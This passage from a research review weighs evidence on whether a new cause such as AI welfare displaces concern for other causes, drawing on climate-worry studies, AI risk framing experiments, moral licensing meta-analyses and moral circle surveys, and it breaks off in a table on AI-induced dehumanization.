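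In the national American survey, people who were one point more worried about Covid were about half a point more worried about climate change. Sisco and colleagues conclude that "worry begets worry". Psychologists call this affect generalization, the spread of fear from one threat to others. People who worried more about Covid were hardly more worried about illegal immigration, so the simpler explanation that anxious people worry about most things doesn't fit the whole pattern. Politics might explain it, since the Americans who took Covid most seriously in 2020 were often the ones who already cared about the climate. The researchers adjusted for party and ideology, but a few survey questions can't capture all of a person's politics.

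### The same Britons before and during Covid

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a fairly strict lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021).

Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the ratings didn't change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for themselves and their families, fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, a standardized effect size of 0.09. Respondents also became more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it, but these changes were just as small.

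In the second survey, people also said which threat was bigger:

| Bigger threat to the future of | Covid | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

This is good evidence that people didn't change their minds about climate change. It is weaker evidence about worry, because someone can think a problem is as serious as ever and still worry about it less. Evensen and colleagues accept that future studies should measure feelings more directly.

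Other events could also have hidden a loss of concern. Between the two surveys, severe wildfires burned in Australia and the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion held large demonstrations. If these events had raised concern as much as Covid lowered it, the two surveys would have shown the same level of concern. But the views of people who had heard of these events changed no more than the views of people who hadn't, so this is probably not the main explanation.

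Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If they are right, a frightening new cause need not displace an established one, but it might displace one that people took up recently.

### What quieter and calmer tweets mean

*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent as Covid spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires, then dropped again.

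Evensen and colleagues found a similar fall on British Twitter. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent before March 2020 to 0.064 percent over the next six months. This fall is too large to come just from people adding tweets about Covid. Tweets with the word "covid" made up only 1.5 percent of the total, and adding that many would have lowered the climate share to about 0.143 percent. Either people wrote fewer tweets about the climate or the total more than doubled.

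The best-known evidence for a limit on worry also comes from Twitter. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) studied almost 19 million tweets about climate change. The annual number of these tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had more users in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). People posted fewer climate tweets when Covid cases and deaths were higher.

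These totals probably exaggerate the pandemic's effect. Greta Thunberg's school strikes had spread around the world in 2019, so interest might have faded in 2020 even without the pandemic, as Downs would have predicted. The daily link with Covid numbers is harder to explain by such a decline. Smirnov and Hsieh also controlled for climate news coverage and natural disasters.

Their argument about worry depends on the tone of the tweets. When Covid cases rose, climate tweets contained less fear, anger and other negative emotion. Smirnov and Hsieh conclude that people were less worried, but tone can change because different people are tweeting. Suppose climate campaigners usually write frightened tweets and official bodies usually don't:

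| | Before Covid | During Covid |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by campaigners | 40, of which 32 express fear | 10, of which 8 express fear |
| Tweets by official bodies | 60, of which 6 express fear | 60, of which 6 express fear |
| Share expressing fear | 38% | 20% |

The share could fall by almost half even if every campaigner were as frightened as before, because they might be tweeting about something else or have no march to tweet about because of the lockdown. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same accounts over time and see whether each account's climate tweets became calmer.

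A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), used three methods of detecting emotion on nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. All three showed less fear and anxiety when Covid surged. The result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method, but it could still reflect a change in who was tweeting. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. If it does reflect worry, people seem to have gradually got used to Covid.

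Surveys have the opposite weakness. A question about climate change makes people think about it, and thinking about a risk, even briefly, can make it more frightening. Someone who hasn't thought about the climate for three months may honestly tell a pollster that she is very worried, then forget about it. Surveys may therefore measure how worried people are when reminded, while tweets are closer to what is on their minds. Worry that appears only when people are reminded can be enough for a campaign that needs them to answer an appeal, but a campaign that needs them to write to a politician unprompted depends on the issue already being on their minds.

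### Lost income after 2008

Before Covid, the main evidence for a finite pool of worry came from the 2008 financial crisis. Whitmarsh and Weber each found that concern about climate change fell during the recession and that more people doubted the problem was real or serious.

Lost income could explain this even if there is no limit on how much people can worry. A family that has lost a salary has a good reason to oppose higher fuel taxes, and may be more comfortable opposing them if they also doubt that the climate is changing. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found more denial of climate change among Americans who felt at economic risk and in places where unemployment had risen. This was true of both Democrats and Republicans. But people who feel at economic risk are also worried, so a limit on worry could explain the finding too.

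Covid also caused job losses, which may help explain why results differ between countries. In Austria, unemployment rose from 8.1 to 12.3 percent in one month, and *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* cites survey data in which concern for the environment fell. In Britain, where Evensen and colleagues found little change, the government paid most of the wages of furloughed workers. This contrast is what we would expect if money worries mattered more than fear of the virus, though two countries are too few to settle the question.

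*The Kids Are Alright*, by Berazneva, McCauley and Matthews, reports an experiment that separated fear of illness from fear about the economy. The researchers asked 555 Americans aged 18 to 25 to guess their state's Covid death rate and unemployment rate in early 2021, then told a random selection of them the true death rate, the true unemployment rate or both. Neither figure detectably changed how highly people ranked protecting the environment among social issues.

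Participants could also give some of their bonus, about a dollar, to Feeding America, a network of food banks, or to the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity. Those who learned that unemployment was much worse than they had thought were 22 percentage points more likely to give to the food banks. They were also 7 points more likely to give to the environmental charity, but chance could easily explain this. The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 26, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large drop in giving to the environmental charity. By 2021 participants had also lived with Covid for a year, so one more statistic may not have worried them much.

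The best evidence that worry can fall comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca (2025), in *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe*, used a survey that happened to be running in nine European countries when the war began in February 2022. People who answered after the invasion were about 0.1 standard deviations less worried about climate change than those who answered in the three months before it. They also felt less close to parties with green policies, but their sense of personal responsibility for the climate didn't differ significantly.

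Energy prices were rising at the time, so lost income is again a possible explanation. But adjusting for energy prices shrank the fall in worry by only about 6 percent, while adjusting for how often people searched for "Ukraine" on Google shrank it by 23 percent. Energy prices explained more of the shift away from green parties, about a quarter of it. But that shift was larger among richer people, who could most easily afford their heating bills, which counts against hardship as the main reason.

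This study has no unaffected country for comparison, and different people answered before and after the invasion. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also can't tell how long the effect lasted, because the survey moved to other countries after August. Evensen and colleagues found a fall of about the same size as this one in how serious Britons thought climate change was for their own families, and they called it very small.

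Results from other countries are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. Rinscheid and Koos, in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, found no loss of support in Germany. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also surveyed people in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023. More than half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 percent were rather or very worried about suffering extreme weather from climate change within three years. Without a matching survey from before the invasion, we can't rule out that worry could have been higher then, but the war clearly hadn't eliminated it.

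A pandemic and a war are far more frightening than most new causes. If they lowered worry about climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, a debate about AI welfare is unlikely to make people worry much less about other issues. It could still draw attention away from those issues, since the evidence that attention is limited is stronger than the evidence that worry is.

### Warnings of extinction and AI's present harms

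The closest evidence on AI comes from the three experiments in which Hoes and Gilardi showed some people headlines about extinction. All the headlines were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups read about different subjects in the same tone. The experiments ran online between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 Americans and Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

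Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about extinction than among people who had read nothing:

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
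| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of displacement. The third experiment's p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which on its own rules out a fall as large as 0.42. The second and third experiments measured impact slightly differently, since people in the third rated every harm on the list and people in the second rated only one of each kind. If both experiments are equally reliable, the best guess is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and could be due to chance.

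None of these ratings measures how worried people are or what they want done. A warning about extinction gives readers no reason to change their minds about whether hiring software is biased. But the critics' complaint is about priorities, and a reader could rate biased software as harmful as ever and still want the government to deal with extinction first.

In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked questions that came closer to measuring people's priorities: whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, how important other social issues were, and which AI policies they supported. The article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, but the data are public, so other researchers could analyze the rest.

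The results can differ when people are asked about policies. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that also mentioned Covid or Russian aggression than after one about the climate alone. Perhaps people's beliefs about a problem are more stable than their support for action on it.

The experiments also can't detect a loss of attention. Participants who read five headlines about extinction didn't have to skip five about bias, and everyone then answered survey questions that reminded them of AI's immediate harms. Outside an experiment, readers have limited time, so reading about extinction can mean reading less about bias, and nobody asks them about bias afterwards. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the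 title, saying that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

The dispute has continued since the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, contrasts them with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because officials can neglect a problem that the public still cares about. A stronger experiment would send people real news for a month, include more stories about extinction for some of them, and record what else they read and whether they donated to groups working on bias.

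### Interest in AI's harms during 2023

In the spring of 2023, warnings of extinction from AI suddenly got far more coverage, so researchers could check outside an experiment whether older worries lost attention. Grunewald, whose analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, compared Google searches, social media followers and grants before and after that spring. He worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

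Groups working on present harms didn't seem to lose funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Several well-known critics of AI companies also gained followers faster than before. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of the funding decisions may have been well under way before the warnings spread.

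The general rise in interest after ChatGPT's release could also have hidden a loss of attention, so Grunewald adjusted for searches about AI in general. In his model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk went with these changes in other searches:

| Search topic | Change (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.5 |
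| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The trend alone is misleading for AI ethics. Searches for it had risen by one standard deviation since the warnings spread, but by the model's estimate they would have risen slightly more without the interest in extinction. The copyright result is less informative, because most people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI.

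The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. A Senate hearing on AI, for example, might lead people to look up both extinction and bias, so searches for both would rise together even if each topic took some attention from the other. Interest in a critic is also a poor measure of interest in her cause. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose with searches about extinction, but some people may have looked her up only to find out why she dismissed the warnings.

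The clearest sign of crowding out was the agenda of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to extinction, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. But Britain might not have held a summit without the fear of extinction, in which case the fourth roundtable was a gain for those causes.

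## Whether doing good for one cause excuses neglect of another

A person who has given to one cause may ignore an appeal for refugees that she would otherwise have answered, because she feels she has done enough good that month. This is called moral licensing, and it can happen when she is as worried about refugees as ever. Licensing could let a new cause displace an older one even if money, airtime and worry had no limits. It is also one possible reason why Dutch donors to an emergency appeal volunteered fewer hours afterwards.

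### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways licensing could work. In one, a good deed acts as credit by improving a person's view of how moral she is. If that view rises above the level she needs to feel comfortable, she can do something selfish without discomfort.

The other explanation treats a good deed as a credential, which changes how a person interprets a later act. Suppose a manager objects to a colleague's racist joke and then hires a white applicant over an equally qualified Black one. He may take his objection as proof that he isn't racist and conclude that he had some other reason for the hire. Someone spending credit may know that she is being selfish, but the manager doesn't think he has done anything wrong.

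If good deeds work as credentials, they should excuse a later act only when that act is open to interpretation and belongs to the same area of life, since objecting to racism doesn't make theft look innocent. If they work as credit, they should excuse acts in other areas too, though people may hold back from anything that would make them look like hypocrites.

If good deeds earn moral credit, a gift to an AI welfare fund could excuse ignoring a famine appeal. A gift that serves as a moral credential would do this only if the donor sees both causes as matters of compassion. She might then reason that someone who cares even about machines can't be heartless, so her refusal must be a practical decision.

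### Monin and Miller's hiring experiments

The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made the idea popular with three experiments in 2001. In one kind of test, some participants first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those who rejected them were then more likely to say that a job would suit a man better than a woman, or a white person better than a Black person. In another test, participants who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for the next.

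Monin and Miller described the workplaces as hostile to women or to Black people. Participants could therefore tell themselves that they were protecting a Black applicant from unpleasant colleagues, the kind of excuse that credentials should make more believable. The effect also appeared when the second task seemed unconnected to the people who had seen the first.

The original effect was large (*d* = 0.87). But the experiments measured prejudice in imaginary hiring decisions, and participants did not have to choose between two causes.

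### Correcting for unpublished studies

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. Published studies tended to have larger effects than unpublished ones. This suggests publication bias, in which journals tend to print studies that found an effect and researchers tend not to submit the others.

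Publication bias can badly distort an average when studies are small, and these had about 81 participants each. If researchers split 81 people into two equal groups, the difference between the groups has to reach a *d* of about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If journals printed only significant results in favor of licensing, every published study of that size would report an effect of at least 0.44, even if the true effect were 0.1.

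Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to remove this distortion. They started with a later and larger collection of studies and corrected its errors. One effect of about 0.5 appeared twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, and both values were too high because the original article had mislabeled its standard errors as standard deviations. The corrected collection had 76 effects, with an average of 0.27.

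Their first method, called PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that small studies need larger effects to reach significance. If journals reject the small studies that found little, the remaining small studies will show bigger effects than the large ones. Kuper and Bott fitted a line to this pattern:

predicted effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

| Participants, in two equal groups | Standard error | Predicted effect |
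|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A perfectly precise study would have a standard error of zero, so the corrected estimate is −0.05.

The second method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely a study is to appear if its result isn't significant. Roughly speaking, it then gives extra weight to the nonsignificant studies that did appear. Suppose 30 published studies have significant results and an average effect of 0.45, while another 20 have nonsignificant results and an average effect of 0.10. The overall average is 0.31. If nonsignificant studies are half as likely to appear, each one counts twice, and the average drops to 0.25. For the licensing studies, the selection model gave 0.18.

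The 95 percent confidence intervals, from −0.26 to 0.16 for the first method and from 0.06 to 0.29 for the second, overlap a little, so chance could explain part of the gap between the estimates. Each method also has its own weaknesses. PET-PEESE assumes that missing studies explain the whole link between sample size and effect size. If researchers recruited fewer people when they correctly expected a large effect, the method would overcorrect. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, because researchers knew very little about when licensing would be strong.

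The selection model's estimate depends on the cutoff between success and failure. Kuper and Bott used the usual 5 percent level, but some licensing researchers treated results just short of it as support. The model counts those results as published failures, so it may underestimate how many real failures are missing. When Kuper and Bott moved the cutoff to between 10 and 30 percent, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or less. They tried this only after seeing that the two methods disagreed, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but 0.18 is still probably too high.

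### Repeating the experiments

Researchers can avoid publication bias by running new experiments and reporting them whatever the result. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories run the same studies, repeated Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 people. It found a licensing effect of *d* = 0.15, about a sixth of the original.

Experiments on charity have replicated less well. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the experiment with 105, 150 and 940 participants and didn't confirm the result in any of the three attempts. Aquino and colleagues had used the same writing task and found that it made people more helpful. Urban and colleagues repeated research in which environmentally friendly behavior had led to cheating, and also found no licensing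 among 1,274 people.

*Moral Licensing*, by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, repeated studies chosen at random from about 110 that could run online, so that skeptics could not pick weak ones. The repeats used samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Of the original findings, 73 percent had shown licensing and 4 percent had shown its opposite, moral consistency. In the repeats, 8 percent showed licensing, 20 percent showed consistency and the rest showed neither.

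These percentages are rough because they come from only 25 findings, and experiments that can't be run online might have held up better. But the results are strong evidence against treating licensing as a general rule of behavior.

### Doing harm and doing less good

Researchers have used "licensing" for two different outcomes. After a good deed, someone might do something bad, such as cheating, or might do less good, such as giving a smaller donation. Displacement concerns the second outcome. If a donor skips a refugee appeal after supporting AI welfare, the refugee charity loses her gift even though she has cheated no one.

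Ferguson and colleagues separated the two outcomes in an analysis of 217 effects from 31,242 people. They also included research on the "foot in the door" technique, in which someone first agrees to a small request and then hears a larger one. In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative ones mean consistency:

| Later act measured | Effects | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| A bad act | 67 | 0.25 |
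| A good act, outside foot-in-the-door research | 109 | 0.03 |
| A good act, after a small request for help | 37 | −0.44 |

People reliably behaved worse only when the researchers measured bad acts. Even that effect may be overestimated, since corrections for publication bias brought it close to zero. Ferguson and colleagues don't treat the corrected figures as the true effect, but they advise other researchers to assume it is smaller than 0.25.

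The second row is the most relevant to causes, and its average is tiny, at 0.03. Donnelly and colleagues' replications show a similar split. The clearest licensing result came from a study of dishonest income reporting, and a weaker one from a study of immoral actions. All five consistency results came from studies of charitable giving or the environment.

Real effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. Across all the studies of good acts, including foot-in-the-door research, Ferguson and colleagues estimate that true effects have an average of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If the effects follow a bell curve, licensing of at least 0.2 would occur in about a fifth of such studies, and consistency of at least that size in about a third. This fits the conditional view, but nobody has found a dependable way to predict which will occur.

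Neither the credits nor the credentials explanation predicted the overall pattern. Ferguson and colleagues expected credentials to work best when both acts belonged to the same area and the second was easy to excuse. They assumed that failing to do good is easier to excuse than doing harm. But in the 87 effects that met both conditions, people did slightly more good after a good deed (*g* = −0.16). When the researchers instead classified bad acts by whether they had a plausible excuse, they found no reliable effect in either direction.

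The results in the third row are encouraging for charities that start with a small request. In one study, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. But the second request in these experiments is usually for more help of the same kind, so they mainly show how a cause can get more help from people who already support it. They provide little evidence about whether agreeing to a small request from an AI welfare group makes someone more generous to a homeless shelter.

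### When other people are watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, think licensing has more to do with reputation than with self-image. On this account, earning a good name takes more effort than keeping one, so people can relax a little once others have seen them do good. The researchers combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which someone observed participants' choices with those in which nobody did:

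| | Observed | Unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Average *g* | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| After correcting for publication bias | 0.51 | −0.01 |

After the correction, the results from observed participants were about nine times as likely if moral licensing exists as if it doesn't. The results from unobserved participants were about nine times as likely if it doesn't exist as if it does. This could explain why so many online experiments fail to find the effect, since people alone at a screen have little reputation to manage.

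But the evidence for strong licensing under observation is limited. It comes from 11 effects and 546 participants, or about 50 people per effect, and publication bias distorts small studies most. The interval around the corrected estimate runs from zero to 0.79. Observed experiments may also differ from unobserved ones in other ways. Monin and Miller's results are also hard to explain by reputation, because a reputation earned in front of one person shouldn't help much with a stranger.

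If Rotella and colleagues are right, a donor who gives privately to an AI welfare fund is unlikely to give less to other charities as a result. An engineer who tells his team about his gift might be more likely to give nothing when they collect for a food bank.

Hong, Tirole and Zhang, in *Moral Licensing*, argue that good behavior in public can lead to more selfish behavior in private. In their theory, making more behavior public can reduce generosity in both settings. People have to do more to stand out in public, and they excuse more selfishness in themselves in private. A charity that publishes its donors' names might therefore draw some of its support away from causes that people help privately.

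### Badges and petitions

Critics of online activism worry that wearing a badge or signing a petition makes people feel they have done enough. In 2014, Kristofferson, White and Peloza published experiments on such token support, comparing people who showed it in public with people who showed it in private. In one, they offered some participants a free poppy, the flower emblem people wear to remember soldiers killed in war, and then gave everyone a chance to donate. According to Civil Society's *Slacktivism report claims that social media campaigns may be in vain*, the average gifts were:

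| Token support | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Poppy to wear in public | $0.34 |
| Poppy in a concealed envelope | $0.86 |
| No poppy | $0.15 |

People who received a free poppy and showed their support publicly gave much less than those who kept it private, but more than twice as much as people who received no poppy. These figures don't show licensing, which would have made the public group give less than the group with no poppy. They suggest that public token support encourages later giving less than private support does. Both poppy groups may also have felt that they owed a donation because they had received something free.

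The token and the later gift supported the same cause, so even a clear drop in giving would not have been displacement. If people who add an AI welfare slogan to their profiles feel they have done enough, AI welfare organizations could be the first to lose donations.

### When one good habit leads to another

Energy and water use are useful for studying what happens after a good deed, because meters record behavior for months without relying on self-reports. Researchers call it a behavioral spillover when a campaign to change one behavior also changes another. In *Beware of side effects?*, Goetz, Mayr and Schubert (2022) ran a campaign in 623 Swiss apartment buildings and compared them with 159 that had none. Over four months, residents received emails that reported their hot water use, gave tips for reducing it and set a 5 percent savings target. The emails did not mention heating.

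Residents cut their hot water use by about 5 percent and also used less energy to heat their rooms. *One thing leads to another* (2024) reports that heating energy fell by 5.6 percent and that the drop persisted a year after the campaign. The building supplies hot water and heating through separate systems, so using less of one doesn't automatically reduce the other. If saving hot water had made residents feel entitled to waste energy, their heating use should have gone up.

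The evidence that the effect lasted into the second year is a little weaker than the evidence for the first. In the 2022 presentation, the second-year estimate was slightly larger but narrowly missed statistical significance. Goetz and colleagues also looked at electricity and detected no change, though they had data for only 41 percent of the buildings.

They think the effect lasted because saving water changed how residents saw themselves. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that some residents turned down the thermostat once and left it there. The bills would show a lasting drop even if those residents never thought about the campaign again.

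Other campaigns have had different results. *Testing Spillovers in Resource Conservation* (2025) describes one in which energy use rose after weekly feedback on water use, as licensing predicts, and another in which energy use fell in summer. NRP 73's *Sustainable consumer behaviour* reports that a range of Swiss interventions produced no negative spillovers overall and some positive ones. That summary includes the hot water campaign, so it is only partly independent evidence.

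How someone comes to do good might matter too. *Nudge for Good?* found that making a generous choice because experimenters had set it as the default didn't make people less generous afterwards. An employee whose company automatically enrolls her in a monthly gift to a new cause might therefore feel little need to balance it by giving less elsewhere.

All the energy studies concern behaviors with the same aim. A resident who takes shorter showers and turns down the heating is saving energy both times, so his consistency is weak evidence of whether he would also give more to a hospice.

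### From good deeds to different causes

Very few experiments have tested whether supporting one cause lowers later support for a different one. In Ferguson and colleagues' collection, only 47 of the 217 effects clearly paired acts from different areas of morality, and some of the later acts were cheating rather than a failure to help. These 47 effects showed licensing on average (*g* = 0.17). But after adjusting for other differences between studies, such as whether the later act was good or bad, the researchers no longer detected a difference in licensing between acts from the same area and acts from different areas.

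Even if there is clear licensing between causes, a new cause could still increase total giving. FernUni Schweiz's *Net effects of moral licensing* describes laboratory experiments in which a first donation reduced the next one, but repeated opportunities to give could raise the total. Suppose someone would give a shelter $10 if nobody else had asked her. If an AI welfare fund asks first, she gives it $6 and then gives the shelter $7. The total rises from $10 to $13, but the shelter loses $3, a substitution rate of 0.5.

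Most of these experiments also measure the second act within minutes of the first, often using a few dollars or a hypothetical choice. A donor who supports AI welfare for ten years will receive hundreds of appeals from other charities. She might feel excused from answering an appeal that arrives the same afternoon she donates, but answer another the following spring. Or she might gradually come to see AI welfare as her share of doing good and stop reading other appeals.

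## Whether concern for animals or machines lowers concern for people

Supporters of AI welfare ask people to care about nonhumans, as animal advocates have done for about two centuries. If sympathy for nonhumans reduces sympathy for people, concern for animals should already have had this effect. Psychologists study the question through the "moral circle", the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral concern.

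### Dividing up moral concern

In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 groups. The groups ranged from immediate family, through friends, fellow citizens and all people, to mammals, plants, rocks and everything in existence. More conservative participants tended to give more units to humans, with a correlation of 0.32.

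This result can't show that caring about animals makes people care less about humans, because the task forces a trade-off. Everyone gets 100 units, however much they care overall, so anyone who gives mammals ten more has to take ten from another group. Waytz and colleagues admit that the limit is artificial, but they think other research shows that people do ration their empathy.

They therefore repeated the task with 263 people who could hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave humans a larger share, though the correlation was weaker (0.14). But the number of units given to humans had almost no correlation with politics (0.04), so liberals' wider circles didn't seem to reduce what they gave to humans.

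The numbers in the second task are hard to interpret. Participants' totals ranged from 10 units to a 1 followed by 53 zeros, and a total that large outweighs all the others combined. Leaving out the most extreme participant didn't change the results, but the next largest totals could have dominated them in the same way. The unlimited version removes the forced trade-off, but it doesn't measure very well whether a real one exists.

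In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) had 899 adults rate their concern for various groups separately and also divide 100 points among them. In the separate ratings, people who cared more about distant groups didn't care less about family and friends. A trade-off appeared only when participants had to divide the points. Because the same people did both tasks, this is good evidence that the limit on points created the trade-off.

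*Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier version of the work, also reports separate ratings from a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and from 3,201 people online. In these samples, people who had more concern for distant others also tended to have more concern for close ones.

The online sample also rated artificial intelligence, such as supercomputers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that liberals had wider moral circles overall, but conservatives showed slightly more concern for AI. Concern for AI may therefore not simply extend the outlook that leads people to care about animals and the environment, and evidence about animals may be a poor guide to it.

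Separate ratings could also miss a small drop in concern. The scale in the representative sample ran only from zero to three, so someone who gives her sister a three would probably still do so if she cared slightly less. Concern for family is also the least likely to fall. Refugees and data workers, by contrast, depend on the sympathy of strangers, and Kirkland and colleagues (2022) cite research in which some people valued animals and ecosystems above human outgroups.

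### Support for animal rights and human rights

Americans who support animal rights also tend to support disadvantaged people. Park and Valentino (2019) analyzed national surveys from 1993, 1994 and 2008 in *Animals Are People Too*. About 30 percent of respondents agreed that animals should have the same moral rights as human beings. People who strongly favored government help with medical bills were 55 percent more likely to agree than people who strongly opposed it. Supporters of animal rights were also more likely to support welfare spending, government help for Black Americans, and citizenship for the American-born children of undocumented immigrants. These links remained after adjusting for political ideology, religion, income and education.

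Another survey question was whether scientists should be allowed to do painful experiments on animals that could improve human health, so respondents had to weigh animals' interests directly against people's. Even here, people who favored more help for the poor and the sick were more likely to oppose the experiments, though people who favored government help for Black Americans were not.

Park and Valentino found a similar pattern in state laws. They compared all 50 states and Washington, D.C., on the Humane Society of the United States' 100-point score for animal protection. States that charged undocumented students the lower in-state tuition scored about nine points higher than states that didn't, after adjusting for the 2012 presidential vote and the size of the livestock industry. States with the broadest hate crime laws scored about 14 points higher than those with the narrowest. But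 states with more generous Medicaid limits didn't tend to have stronger animal laws.

Research on "moral expansiveness", or how far a person's moral concern extends beyond family and other close groups, supports the same conclusion. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that researchers measure it in degrees, from accepting that a being has basic rights to feeling obligations toward it that override others. Crimston and colleagues, who introduced the scale in 2016, found that people who base their morality on preventing harm and on fairness tend to have broader moral concern, and that people with broader concern are more likely to volunteer.

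All these findings compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person starts to care more about animals. Suppose Ana rates her concern for people at 80 and for animals at 60, while Ben rates his at 40 and 20. Both then watch a film about factory farms. Each becomes ten points more concerned about animals and five points less concerned about people, which leaves Ana at 75 for people and 70 for animals, and Ben at 35 and 30. A survey would still find that the person who cares more about animals also cares more about people, even though the film lowered both viewers' concern for people. Reinstein found a similar reversal in charitable giving when he followed each household over time.

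Park and Valentino suggest that some people have a broad idea of who deserves rights, which shapes their views of both humans and animals. They also suggest that attitudes to animals may affect attitudes to people. The writer Charles Patterson, for example, argues that once societies accepted the exploitation of animals, they found it easier to exploit people. If that is right, campaigns for animals could help people too. However, surveys taken at a single time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

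### The animal society that helped to protect children

In 1874, Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, learned that a woman was beating a young girl in her care, Mary Ellen Wilson. Wheeler turned to Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals eight years earlier. The society's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, helped persuade a court to remove the girl, and a jury convicted the woman of assault. Bergh and Gerry then helped found the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, which began work in 1875.

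The case shows that a movement for animals can supply leaders and legal skill to a cause for people. It therefore refutes the claim that concern for animals always reduces concern for people, but it can't show how often such help occurs. People remember this case because it is striking, and there is no record of any children's charities that never opened because their likely founders were busy working for animals.

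The order of events also matters, because in New York an older cause for animals helped a new one for people. Critics of AI welfare fear that a new cause for nonhumans will take from older causes for people. Bergh's society may even have lost something, since Gerry later spent much of his time on children.

### When machines seem to have feelings

The best evidence for a harmful effect doesn't depend on scarce sympathy. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people mentally place it closer to humans. Their idea of a human then shifts toward the machine, so they attribute less depth and emotion to real people. They tested this in five experiments, each comparing a machine that seemed emotional with one that seemed less so:

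| Participants | More emotional machine | Less emotional machine | Effect on views of people | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | More support for harsh working conditions | 0.38 |
| 451 | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Less humanity attributed to people | 0.32 |
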